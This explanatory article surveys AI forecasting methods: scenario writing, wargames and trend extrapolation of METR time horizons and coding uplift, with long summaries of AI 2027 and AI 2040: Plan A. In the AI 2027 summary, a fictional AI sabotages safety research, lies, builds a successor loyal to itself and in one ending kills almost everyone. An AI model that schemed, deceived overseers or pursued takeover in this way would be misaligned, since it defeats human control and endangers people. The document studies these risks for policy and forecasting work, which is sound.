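# Scenario forecasting of transformative AI: written scenarios, wargames and predicted dates

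## What are scenarios, wargames and trend forecasts, and what do they try to predict?

Scenario forecasting of transformative AI is the attempt to predict how and when very powerful artificial intelligence might arrive, and how governments, companies and the public would respond. Transformative AI means AI that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. No AI-driven change of that size has yet run its course, so forecasters cannot count past cases the way an insurer counts house fires. They mostly write scenarios, run wargames and extrapolate measured trends.

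A scenario is a detailed account of one way the future could go, showing how events in technology, politics and business might affect one another. In a scenario, a company might train a new system, prompting a rival government to react in a way that changes what the company does next. The best-known recent example is *AI 2027*, which a small research group called the AI Futures Project published in April 2025.

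In a wargame, people play opposing or interacting decision-makers, and their choices change what happens next. A facilitator, rulebook or computer model determines the results of those choices, a process called adjudication. A tabletop exercise is a shorter, discussion-based form in which players in assigned roles respond to an unfolding situation. The two terms overlap in practice. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, call their game Intelligence Rising a tabletop exercise and then discuss its limitations as a wargame. Its players act for states such as the US and China and for technology firms, all seeking advanced AI. A game produces a set of decisions that people made under pressure, with opponents in the room. This is the main difference from scenario planning, in which participants explore possible futures as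 a team, according to Avin's *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (2024).

Trend extrapolation extends a measured trend to estimate when it will reach a chosen level. One common measure is the time horizon, the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, where length is the time a skilled human would need. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the best AI has a time horizon of 4 hours and that this doubles every four months. Reaching 256 hours would take six doublings, or 24 months. If each doubling might take anywhere from three to six months, the wait is 18 to 36 months. The forecast is therefore a date with a range around it, and the true range is wider because the trend may bend and 256 hours may be the wrong level to care about. Avin warns of feedback and sudden breaks in such trends, and adds that the measurements need constant replacement.

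### Forecasts, scenarios and plans

A forecast gives the probability of an event that people can later check. Many statements about AI don't do this. The AI company Anthropic has predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people in all areas) by early 2027. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, finds that some of Anthropic's wording implies a probability above 50% and some does not. Checking the prediction could also be slow, since a company may keep its most powerful systems in-house.

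A scenario describes one specific path to an outcome, and that path can be improbable even when every step in it is reasonable. If a scenario has ten steps, each with an 80% chance of happening given the earlier ones, the whole sequence has about an 11% chance (0.8^10). Every further detail lowers that figure, though it may well make the story more convincing. The probability of the final event is the total across all the paths that lead to it. Someone can therefore think an event is quite likely by 2035 and still think any particular story of how it happens is very unlikely.

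A plan sets out what somebody intends to do, while a prescriptive scenario shows what its writers think should happen. *AI 2027*, from the AI Futures Project, is not prescriptive and follows a course that the group considered plausible. The group's 2026 scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, is prescriptive. It is built around an international agreement that the group would like to see, which is not offered as a prediction.

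Scholars have not made these distinctions clearer. *Defining scenario* (Spaniol, 2018) traces decades of complaints about the word "scenario" back to a 1991 remark that few techniques in futures studies had caused so much confusion.

### Kahn at RAND, Wack at Shell

Scenarios and wargames share an early history at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute that began using wargames in many of its studies for the US Department of Defense in the 1950s. According to OPAnalytics, RAND also claims to have pioneered "alternative futures (also called scenarios)", and names Herman Kahn and Olaf Helmer as key figures. Kahn, a nuclear strategist, became famous with *On Thermonuclear War* in 1960. INFORMS's *Herman Kahn at RAND* records that he left soon afterwards to co-found the Hudson Institute.

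The Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios* describes a scenario as a hypothetical sequence of events that could plausibly lead to some situation. Following the sequence helps an analyst find the branching points, where a critical decision could send events another way. It also forces the analyst to deal with details that are easy to skip in abstract discussion, and it supplies artificial case histories where real ones are scarce, as they were for nuclear war.

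Critics objected that such stories could mislead by drifting too far from reality. The Hudson Institute answered that a scenario is "not used as a predictive device", so any fault lies with the particular scenario and not with the method. This is fair, but if a scenario predicts nothing, later events cannot show that it was bad, and readers can judge it only by its plausibility. Plausibility is a weak test, as the Institute partly concedes in the same text when it observes that history tends to take courses most observers would have found implausible.

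The oil company Royal Dutch/Shell took up Kahn's approach for business. Since 1965 it had used a planning system that looked six years ahead and largely assumed more of the same. Its longer-range studies then suggested that oil would shift from a buyers' market to a sellers' market. Pierre Wack, an economist who ran the group's business environment division from 1971 to 1981, explains in *Scenarios* (Harvard Business Review, 1985) that the early attempts failed. For France, the planners combined two uncertainties, whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether the government would liberalise the oil market, into four scenarios, which pointed to obvious and conflicting strategies. A later set for the whole group gave top management nothing to act on.

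Wack's remedy was to separate uncertain events from "predetermined" ones, which had already happened, or almost certainly would, but whose consequences had not yet unfolded. For example, when heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, a flood will reach the towns downstream within days. The planners went through the oil-exporting countries one by one and found none with both ample reserves and ample ability to spend the income. The countries with the most oil to spare would therefore have good reason to leave it in the ground.

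In September 1972 Shell's planners presented two families of scenarios. In one, an oil supply disruption came in 1975, when a price agreement was due for renegotiation. The other showed what would have to be true for supply to stay sufficient, and included what became known as the "three-miracles" scenario. The first miracle was in exploration. Shell's staff gave each oil province a 30% chance of yielding the reserves needed, but only a very small chance that all of them would do so together. With just three provinces and independent odds, the chance is below 3%. The scenario's improbability was useful because it showed managers how much their ordinary expectations took for granted.

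The disruption came in autumn 1973, well before the date in the scenario. Gruetzemacher and colleagues repeat the usual verdict that scenario planning helped Shell outperform the rest of its industry in the crisis. Wack himself was more modest, reporting that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on the scenarios in the months after the presentation. He concluded that the real target was managers' picture of the world, and Harvard Business Review (2013) likewise holds that Shell's practice was never really about predicting the future.

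### The year of what?

AI forecasters publish dates for different events. The AI Futures Project uses several milestones, including the Automated Coder. Under its August 2026 definition, this milestone is reached when the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers' work, indicates progress towards this milestone. An uplift of 2 means that they work twice as fast.

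A Superhuman AI Researcher is a more demanding milestone. A company has one when it would choose automated researchers alone over the world's best human researchers working without AI. Besides writing code, the AI must have what AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) calls research taste, the ability to pick promising directions, choose experiments and learn from the results. A later milestone is Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. AI Futures Project now uses the term AGI to mean this.

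Superintelligence is AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project defines "much better" as a gap between the AI and the best humans that is twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional. Takeoff is the period of fast progress between the automation of AI research and superintelligence. It needs a separate forecast because people who agree on when research will be automated may disagree by years about how long takeoff will last. In December 2025, Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would come within a year of an Automated Coder and a 60% chance that it would come within three years.

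The predicted date depends heavily on the choice of event. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, but gave Top-Expert-Dominating AI only a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Nine months earlier, the evaluation organisation METR had forecast a different event in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). Some of the difference between those forecasts reflects news that came out in the meantime. A 2023 survey of AI academics, which the AI Futures Project cites, shows the effect of definitions more clearly, because the median answer for AGI was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another.

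People also ask when AI will have particular consequences. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the newsletter writer Zvi lists the time until AI has some impact on the physical world, until humans are out of the loop in AI research, until AI has visibly taken over, and until the "Point of No Return", after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. One person's record can mix different milestones. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives a history of AGI medians for Daniel Kokotajlo, another of its forecasters. The November 2020 entry is based on a remark about the point of no return, and the November 2023 entry on an estimate of when AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs.

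The predicted dates also depend on conditions. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) estimated when a company would internally develop a "superhuman coder", a somewhat stronger milestone than the Automated Coder. This could happen well before the public saw it. The forecast also assumed no large catastrophe, no slowdown by governments or companies, and no serious disruption of supply chains. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project admitted that it had been unclear about such assumptions, and said it would from then on base its dates on AI advancing as fast as is technically feasible. A delay caused by government intervention would therefore not count as an error in those forecasts.

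### Median, mode and percentiles

Even after defining the event, a careful forecaster assigns probabilities to many years, but newspapers tend to report only one of those years. Here is an invented forecast for an AI milestone, made at the end of 2026.

| Year of arrival | Chance | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 16% | 26% |
| 2029 | 9% | 35% |
| 2030 | 6% | 41% |
| 2031 | 5% | 46% |
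| 2032 | 4% | 50% |
| 2033–2042 | 20% (2% a year) | 70% |
| 2043–2062 | 20% (1% a year) | 90% |
| Later or never | 10% | 100% |

The mode, or most likely year, is 2028. The median, the date by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened, is the end of 2032. The chance reaches 10% by the end of 2027 (the 10th percentile) and 90% by the end of 2062 (the 90th percentile). The median is more than four years later than the mode because the many later years, though individually unlikely, together hold much of the probability. A forecaster with this view can truthfully name 2028 as the most likely year while giving an 84% chance that the event will not happen that year.

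News can also change the median without changing the mode. If a setback moves five percentage points of probability from 2029–2032 into the following decade, the median moves two years later, to the end of 2034, but the mode stays at 2028.

Real forecasts have this lopsided shape. In December 2025, Lifland's median forecast for the Automated Coder was mid-2032. The 10th percentile was mid-2027, five years earlier, and the 90th percentile was 2085, more than fifty years later.

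Mixing up the two statistics has produced misleading headlines. When the AI Futures Project released a new model at the end of 2025, the Guardian, the Independent and others reported that the group had pushed back its predictions. The group objected that the articles had compared its old modal year, 2027, with a different kind of number from the new model. The new number was the date the model produces when every input is set to its median, which can differ a good deal from the median of many runs with randomly drawn inputs. Kokotajlo's predictions had moved later, but by less than a comparison with 2027 suggests. His median for AGI was 2028 as of April 2025 and December 2030 as of January 2026.

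## How is a scenario of advanced AI written?

The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027* forwards from the present. The team drafted the first period, up to mid-2025, by asking what would happen next, then did the same for each following period until the story reached an ending. They were not aiming for any particular ending. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) report scrapping the draft and starting again many times before they had a version they found plausible.

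Working forwards ties each chapter to the one before it. In the chapter on mid-2026, China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power, and its best company trails the American leader by six months. Stealing the leader's model would help. But Chinese intelligence expects to manage this perhaps only once before security tightens, so the leadership has to choose between stealing the current model and waiting for a better one. China steals the next model in February 2027. A writer who began with the theft and worked backwards could easily have skipped why it happened then.

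Many of the numbers came from separate forecasts of computing power, timelines, takeoff, security and the goals that AI systems might acquire. Up to the end of 2026, the story mostly continues existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027, AI speeds up AI research, and the old trends become a much weaker guide. The team thought the progress it described for 2027 could plausibly happen about five times slower or faster. At the slow end, that year's progress would take until the end of 2031. Eli Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the overall pace was close to Daniel Kokotajlo's median when the writing began.

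The team also ran about 25 tabletop exercises and collected comments from more than 100 people, including dozens of experts in AI governance and dozens in technical work. In the exercises, each player pursued the interests of one role, so no single author decided how everybody would react. Expert comments can identify steps that look wrong to people who know the field, but they can't show that a step will happen, and the team admits that the scenario is still mostly guesswork. Scott Alexander, a well-known blogger, then rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

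After finishing the first ending, the team returned to a branching point in October 2027 and wrote a second by asking what would most likely lead from there to an outcome it had already chosen, humans staying in control. Treating the two endings as equally serious predictions is a misreading, because the team wrote only the first by asking what seemed most plausible at each step.

### OpenBrain, DeepCent and the vote

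The story follows two fictional companies. OpenBrain is American and three to nine months ahead of its rivals, and DeepCent is its Chinese competitor. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research. AI Futures Project measures this speedup with a progress multiplier. At a multiplier of 1.5, the company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. Better algorithms account for only about half of AI progress, and more computing power for the rest, so a multiplier of 10 speeds up overall progress about fivefold.

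| Date in the story | System | What it can do | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | Codes well, but needs careful management | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | Almost matches top human experts at research engineering | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | Codes better than any human | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, in hundreds of thousands of copies | Does most of the research, with humans giving high-level feedback | 10 |
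| September 2027 | Agent-4 | Beats every human at AI research | 50 |

After China steals Agent-2, the American president authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do little damage. OpenBrain keeps its best systems in-house and in July releases a cheaper one that still outperforms the typical OpenBrain employee. Hiring of new programmers nearly stops.

Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from those its developers intended. Training rewarded it mainly for succeeding at difficult tasks, and except in narrow areas, the training process could not distinguish honest answers from answers that merely looked honest. Researchers find that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their work on some safety tasks, as if the system had been sabotaging that work. Probes of its internal activity also detect a lot of thinking about deception and AI takeover. A whistleblower leaks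 a memo about the problem to the New York Times, and the government sets up a joint oversight committee with the company. The committee must decide whether to keep using Agent-4, without proof that it is misaligned and with DeepCent only two months behind.

In the race ending, Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4, and by the end of 2027 Agent-5 is advising senior officials. During 2028 it directs the construction of a robot economy that produces a million robots a month by the end of the year, while the US and China stockpile new weapons. A peace deal in 2029 replaces both countries' systems with a jointly designed AI called Consensus-1. The deal is really a bargain between two misaligned AIs, and in mid-2030 Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

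In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to stop and reassess. Staff lock the shared memory through which copies of Agent-4 coordinate, bring in dozens of outside researchers, question isolated copies and catch them telling contradictory lies. They shut Agent-4 down and build Safer-1, which has to reason in readable English. It multiplies research speed by 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4. To make up for the delay, the president merges rival American projects into OpenBrain, which raises its share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. An aligned successor follows within months, and superintelligence arrives in April 2028, four months later than in the race ending. DeepCent's AI, still misaligned, secretly betrays the Chinese government in negotiations with its American counterpart. By 2030 a bloodless coup has brought elections to China, and most people are materially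 well off. A committee of ten to twenty executives and officials controls the AI.

The vote is less decisive than the layout of the story suggests, because the good ending also needs rival companies to give up their projects without a court fight and an alignment method that works within a few months. Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* compares this ending to a Hail Mary pass, a last desperate throw in American football. The team said it would not recommend many of the choices in either branch.

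The story also depends heavily on a guess about how AI models will reason. In March 2027 OpenBrain lets its models reason in strings of numbers that people cannot read, whereas earlier models wrote out their reasoning as text. The team concedes that if the systems that first automate AI research still reason in mostly faithful English, developers would spot misalignment far more easily, and the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic". The scenario doesn't include that alternative, but the team invited others to write their own branches and planned to give out thousands of dollars in prizes for the best.

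### Several futures at once

Other organisations deal with this problem by writing several scenarios from different assumptions. The UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science) started its 2026 set from six critical uncertainties, factors it judged both highly influential and very hard to predict. *AI Scenarios 2030* describes how staff used research and expert judgement to combine these in different ways into five contrasting, internally consistent stories. If each uncertainty had just two possible settings, there would be 64 combinations (2^6), so most of the skill lies in choosing which few to write up.

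*The future of AI*, by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, also has five scenarios. They run from "The Plateau", a new "AI winter" in which progress and investment dry up, to an intelligence explosion in which AI rapidly improves itself. Each scenario has a year-by-year storyline and more than one possible ending. The think tank varied its assumptions about how fast AI advances and how concentrated power becomes, to show which problems each combination would create for policymakers. It began with a systematic procedure, drafted the stories using its staff's judgement, and revised them after structured sessions with independent experts. It also exchanged ideas informally with the *AI 2027* team. In Canada, the think tank CIGI and the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, also used several scenarios in a 2025 exercise.

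A plateau scenario is useful in such a set because it changes which policies look sensible. A government that had read only *AI 2027* might put all its effort into emergency powers over a single leading company. If progress stalled instead, that government would have focused on the wrong problem, and ordinary questions about jobs, competition and privacy would matter more. Officials can try a policy in every scenario to look for measures that do reasonably well in all of them. GO-Science left British government action out of its scenarios so that officials could add a policy and consider what it would change. *AI 2027* had to include government reactions because it was meant to predict what would happen.

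A set of scenarios is harder to prove wrong than a single scenario. GO-Science expects the real future to contain elements of all five of its scenarios. That is sensible, but it means that nobody can give the five probabilities that add up to 100%, or easily show that one of them was wrong. *AI 2027* predicts dates, revenues and test scores that anyone can check. Shell's failed early scenarios for France showed that a set helps a decision-maker only if somebody works out which actions would work in all the scenarios.

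### A scenario as a recommendation

Critics of *AI 2027* complained that it offered no practical way forward. The AI Futures Project responded with *AI 2040: Plan A*, released on 9 July 2026. The plan is a recommendation, but *AI 2040* presents what happens after the policies take effect as a real prediction. Alexander, who helped with the writing, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the authors have America make only good choices, while all other countries follow their own interests and try to thwart America when doing so benefits them.

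The plot depends on a deal between the US and China in 2029. Neither side trusts the other, so the deal has to work even if both try to cheat. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which is feasible because few companies design them and few factories make them. They then trace existing chips through customer records and data centres' high electricity use. The authors estimate that this would find 98.5% of them. The chips go into data centres where each side's inspectors can check what the other is doing.

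The remaining 1.5% of chips limits how long it is safe to wait. The authors calculate that if China or the US hid that many chips for a secret project, it would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. There are other reasons not to wait too long. Arms control agreements tend to break down eventually, and chips and algorithms keep improving, so a dangerous system might one day need only a university laboratory's hardware.

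The two countries therefore let AI advance under a ceiling on capabilities that they raise together. AI companies must publish their research, which allows dozens of firms to catch up with the leaders and leaves no secret breakthroughs to race for. In the mid-2030s everyone pauses development at systems roughly as able as the most brilliant humans. Guards, monitoring and slow network connections keep these systems inside their data centres, so the plan does not require them to be trustworthy. During the pause, the systems work on alignment in numbers no human research field could match. Around 2040, once people are very confident that the systems are aligned, governments give them the final say over a few matters such as nuclear weapons. Superintelligence comes after that, rather than in 2030 as in the default forecast.

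The authors compare this course with four others the US might take. Plan B is to sabotage foreign projects to buy time. Under Plan C, the leading American developers spend their lead on safety work, roughly as in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. Plan D is to keep racing, and Plan S is to shut down advanced AI development altogether. The authors have some sympathy for Plan S, but think it would be hard to win support for a complete halt and that the halt would eventually collapse.

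### Scenario scrutiny

The authors wrote their recommendation as a story partly to test it. They call this test scenario scrutiny, and AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* describes the procedure. Someone proposing a policy tries to write a plausible scenario in which it makes the world better, repeatedly asking what happens next. The writer also asks whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that every government, company and person is doing what best serves their interests, given what the others are doing. An AI treaty that works only because no country looks for a way out of it would fail this check.

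Liability for AI companies is one of the group's own examples. Suppose Congress passes a law in 2026 that makes developers pay for harm caused by their systems, even when the developer was not careless. In the world of *AI 2027*, that law may well prevent some risky public releases early on, because injured customers could sue. By September 2027, however, OpenBrain is using Agent-4 internally to make its research fifty times faster, without knowing whether the system is aligned, and its Chinese rival DeepCent is two months behind. If OpenBrain carries on, it may lose control of Agent-4, and the threat of damages is a weak deterrent if no functioning court is left to award them. If it stops, it hands the lead to China. OpenBrain would face the same dilemma without the law, and it probably makes the same choice.

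That result depends on the scenario. Someone who worries mainly about criminals misusing AI can describe a world in which courts survive, victims sue and companies take more care. In that world, the law does some good. The group accepts this reply, and accepts that a modest policy need not solve the whole problem. But it asks the policy's supporters to describe a world in which the policy matters, then consider how likely that world is and how much they had to distort the story to reach it.

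The group's own plan failed the test at first. In an early version of the new scenario, the US and China agreed to pause before either had a superhuman coder. The group then realised that a robust agreement would need ways to verify compliance, and that much of the technology did not exist. They added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it, and moved verification up their list of real-world priorities. This is the best evidence for the method so far, although it comes from the people who promote it and concerns a gap that an arms control specialist might have pointed out without a story.

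A policy can pass the test and still be bad. The group compares the test to requiring a blueprint from every firm that bids for a building contract, which weeds out unrealistic bids without deciding who should win. One reader objected that the equilibrium question assumes rational leaders, when many important decisions come from ego or whim. The group had partly allowed for this by noting that people do not always act in their own best interests, and that a writer who relies on such behaviour should explain why it occurs. A more serious problem is that a test run only in *AI 2027* will favour policies designed for a race between two countries with misaligned AI. But the group also recommends policies that would work in many other plausible worlds, and the scenario sets from GO-Science and the Centre for Future Generations provide some of those worlds.

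### Objections and replies

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of claims about AI, objects to the storytelling. The group partly agrees, conceding that readers can't tell from a story which details the writers are sure of, and that a sentence such as "then, with 38% probability, the United States nationalizes AGI" would be absurd in one. Writing a story can also make the writers more confident while they remain confused about the parts they didn't think through. Lifland told AXRP that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that working through a specific hypothesis in detail is valuable even if that hypothesis is unlikely. This justifies writing a scenario, but gives readers little reason to believe it. The footnotes and background forecasts let a patient reader separate the firmer claims from the guesses, but many people will read only the story.

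The economic commentator James Pethokoukis considers the economic premise implausible. In *AI 2027*, the robot economy of 2028 would double in about a year if it had to operate alone. In Plan A, the US pays every citizen a dividend that rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices, which means it doubles every four months. The authors argue that once AI can do most office work and direct robots that build factories and more robots, the supply of human workers no longer limits growth. They published a supplement on the economics to support this.

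Zvi regards the growth forecasts as too optimistic, but agrees with the journalist Shakeel Hashim that slower growth would barely affect the recommendations. That is true of the chip controls and inspections, which do not need an economic boom, but less so of the politics. Part of the argument for Plan A over a shutdown is that steady progress and generous payments would give people a reason to keep the deal going, but with ordinary growth there would be far less to hand out.

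Several reviewers worried about how much has to go right for Plan A to work. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, at first thought it needed too many improbable things to happen, but then decided that this was because the problem is very hard and nobody had a better plan. Ryan Greenblatt, one of its authors, agrees that Plan A is unlikely to happen, but argues that a partial or badly executed version would still help because verification and openness achieve a good deal by themselves. If he is right, the low odds of the whole scenario happening matter less than they would for a prediction.

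However, a deal that collapses halfway could be worse than no deal. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* points out that the world would enter any renewed race with a large stock of unused potential, so the race would be much faster and more dangerous than if nobody had slowed down. This matters little to someone who thinks an intelligence explosion is coming anyway and is 99% likely to kill everyone. But if the risk of extinction is 10% and shortages of computing power would otherwise prevent an explosion, the plan could create the danger it is meant to avoid. The proposed safeguard is "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each of the main powers would be able to wipe out the world's stock of AI chips if another broke the deal, leaving nobody with the means to race. That may deter cheating, but it is also one more part of the plan that has to work under extreme pressure.

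Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who commented on drafts, complained that Plan A mixes optimism and forecast so much that readers cannot tell which events are goals and which are there for realism. Thomas Larsen, one of the authors, referred him to a supplement that separates them, though this helps only readers who consult it. Other critics dispute some of its political predictions. Some doubt that China would sign a deal that left it permanently behind, while the authors expect China to welcome an enforced tie in a race it is losing. A reader of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* announcement noticed that the scenario never mentions the possibility of a government takeover of the AI companies, even though AI dominates the 2028 election in the story and voters dislike the companies. The omission is odd because the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* includes a soft form of nationalisation.

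Most of these disputes stem from a disagreement about whether superintelligence is coming soon. The journalist Timothy B. Lee finds the premise so implausible that he struggles to know where to begin. Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, says he would side with the critics if he were confident that AI was a normal technology, and would be closer to the authors if he were confident that superintelligence was due in 2030. He is confident of neither, so he suggests that both camps agree now on a list of warning signs, such as unemployment above 25%, and commit to seriously considering a slowdown if enough of them appear by a set date. Zvi likes the idea but doubts that anyone could hold people to the commitment, since they have already crossed many of the red lines they once thought obvious.

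## How does a trend become a predicted year?

Forecasters who extrapolate AI trends disagree about the present level, how fast it is growing, whether that growth rate will change, and the level at which the predicted event would happen.

Many forecasts start from the time horizon, a measure that METR introduced in March 2025 and explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to complete tasks as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of their successful times. (If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the geometric mean is four hours, because 2 × 8 = 4 × 4.) An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacks, in which the agent gets a passing score without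 doing the work properly.

METR next fits a logistic curve, which slopes down from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. One way to write it is:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (L ÷ H)^k)

Here L is the time a human needs, H is the 50% time horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If H is two hours and k is 1, the AI has a 50% chance of succeeding at two-hour tasks, 80% at half-hour tasks and 20% at eight-hour tasks. Its 80% time horizon is therefore half an hour.

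A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and AI agents usually finish them several times faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR times are new to the task, like a newly hired contractor, and someone who already knew the project would need less time. A thousand one-hour maths problems count as separate one-hour tasks, not a single thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one.

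*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The best public models reached 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. METR needed harder tasks because its older ones could no longer give reliable measurements above 16 hours. But long tasks are expensive to time. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection in January, it had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but had measured human times for only five and relied on estimates for the rest.

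### From a level to a date

If the doubling time stays constant, the calculation is short:

months to target = doubling time × log2(target ÷ present level)

The logarithm is the number of doublings between the present level and the target. Going from 27 hours to a target task of 2,000 hours, about one working year, would take 6.2 doublings. At METR's rate that is 22 months, which leads to autumn 2028. Reaching a target of 167 hours, one working month, would take less than ten months.

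A mistake about the present level shifts the predicted date by a fixed number of months. If the true horizon is half of what METR measured, the date moves 3.6 months later, which is one doubling time. Larger mistakes are possible. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) discusses an estimate of 12 hours with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are 3.7 doublings apart, or 13 months at the November rate.

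An error in the doubling time shifts the predicted date more for distant targets, because the error repeats with every doubling. METR's January update shortened its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, which would move the working-year target from 34 months away to 27.

The doubling time seems more reliable than the time horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for failed human attempts and for human times that METR had only estimated. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Counting the failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a consistent error in the human times, as large as the usual spread between people, would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had used more skilled people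 on the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time too.

None of these checks deals with the difference between test tasks and ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often coding agents complete real research tasks inside the company without help. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Naam uses this kind of data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that the benchmark trend is badly misleading. Naam calculates that the 80% horizon on real work is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, and that the usual extrapolation of benchmark scores gives horizons 33 to 41 times longer. Naam adds that OpenAI's 80% horizon has grown far more slowly than the benchmark trend.

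The two accounts are compatible. Rough METR-style curves through OpenAI's figures put the 50% horizon at about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, so it doubled about every five months. The same curves put the 80% horizon at 13 minutes in March and 16 in October. Agents became much better at long tasks but remained unreliable on quite short ones. A forecaster who thinks full automation requires reliability should therefore expect it later than one who thinks a company can retry failed tasks. If the gap between benchmarks and real work stayed at a factor of 33, it would delay a given level of performance on real work by five doublings, or 18 months. If Naam is right that the gap is growing, the delay is growing too.

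### Extrapolating the speedup

Another weakness of time-horizon forecasts is that nobody knows what horizon an AI needs before a company can do without human programmers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, even doubt that any finite horizon would be enough. In August 2026 they therefore added a forecast based on coding uplift, the speedup that AI gives software engineers.

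An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the forecasters extrapolate (uplift − 1). Going from 1.5x to 2x therefore counts as one doubling, from 0.5 to 1. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months for (uplift − 1), and an uplift of 20x at the Automated Coder milestone. On these estimates, (uplift − 1) has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log2(19) ≈ 4.25 doublings. At five months each, the doublings take about 21 months from mid-August 2026, which puts the milestone in May 2028.

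Changing one input at a time shows which of them matter.

| Present uplift | Doubling time | Uplift needed | Doublings | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | 4.25 | May 2028 |
| 2x | 3.5 months | 20x | 4.25 | November 2027 |
| 1.2x | 5 months | 20x | 6.57 | May 2029 |
| 4x | 5 months | 20x | 2.66 | September 2027 |
| 2x | 5 months | 32x | 4.95 | September 2028 |

The present uplift makes the largest difference here. The 1.2x value comes from a METR study that found a speedup of between 1.04x and 1.2x, though METR thought this too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The 4x value is the average answer in an Anthropic staff survey of April 2026. Kokotajlo settled on 2x after also considering a private estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of 1.7x for AI research work as a whole.

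The doubling time also comes largely from Anthropic's surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. That is a twelvefold rise in (uplift − 1), or a doubling about every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to 3.5 months because Anthropic's newest model at the time, Claude Mythos Preview, was well above the company's long-term trend. Employees may overestimate how much AI helps them, but a consistent exaggeration has little effect on the growth rate. Kokotajlo still chose five months, partly in deference to Greenblatt and Eli Lifland, who thought the doubling time was longer.

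The target is the least troublesome input. The full AI Futures Model gives a median of 32x, which Kokotajlo lowered to 20x because the model doesn't account for the possible use of AI on coding tasks it does less efficiently than people. The choice between these figures moves the date by only about four months. By contrast, plausible targets for time horizons differ by a factor of 80 or more.

The group's third method uses revenue. In an earlier, cruder version from December 2025, AI Futures Project started with the leading AI companies' revenue, about $20 billion a year, and assumed it would keep growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion, close to the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. For the August version, the group instead estimated what revenue would go with an Automated Coder. All three methods then gave similar dates, which surprised the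 forecasters and somewhat encouraged them, although the same three people chose the inputs for each method.

### Growth that reaches infinity

All of these calculations assume a constant doubling time. With superexponential growth, the doublings themselves get faster. The original timelines model for *AI 2027* included a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the one before. It started in 2025 from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and a first doubling of 4.5 months. The second took 4.05 months, the third about 3.6, and so on. The total time for n doublings is:

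4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(n−1)) = 45 × (1 − 0.9^n) months

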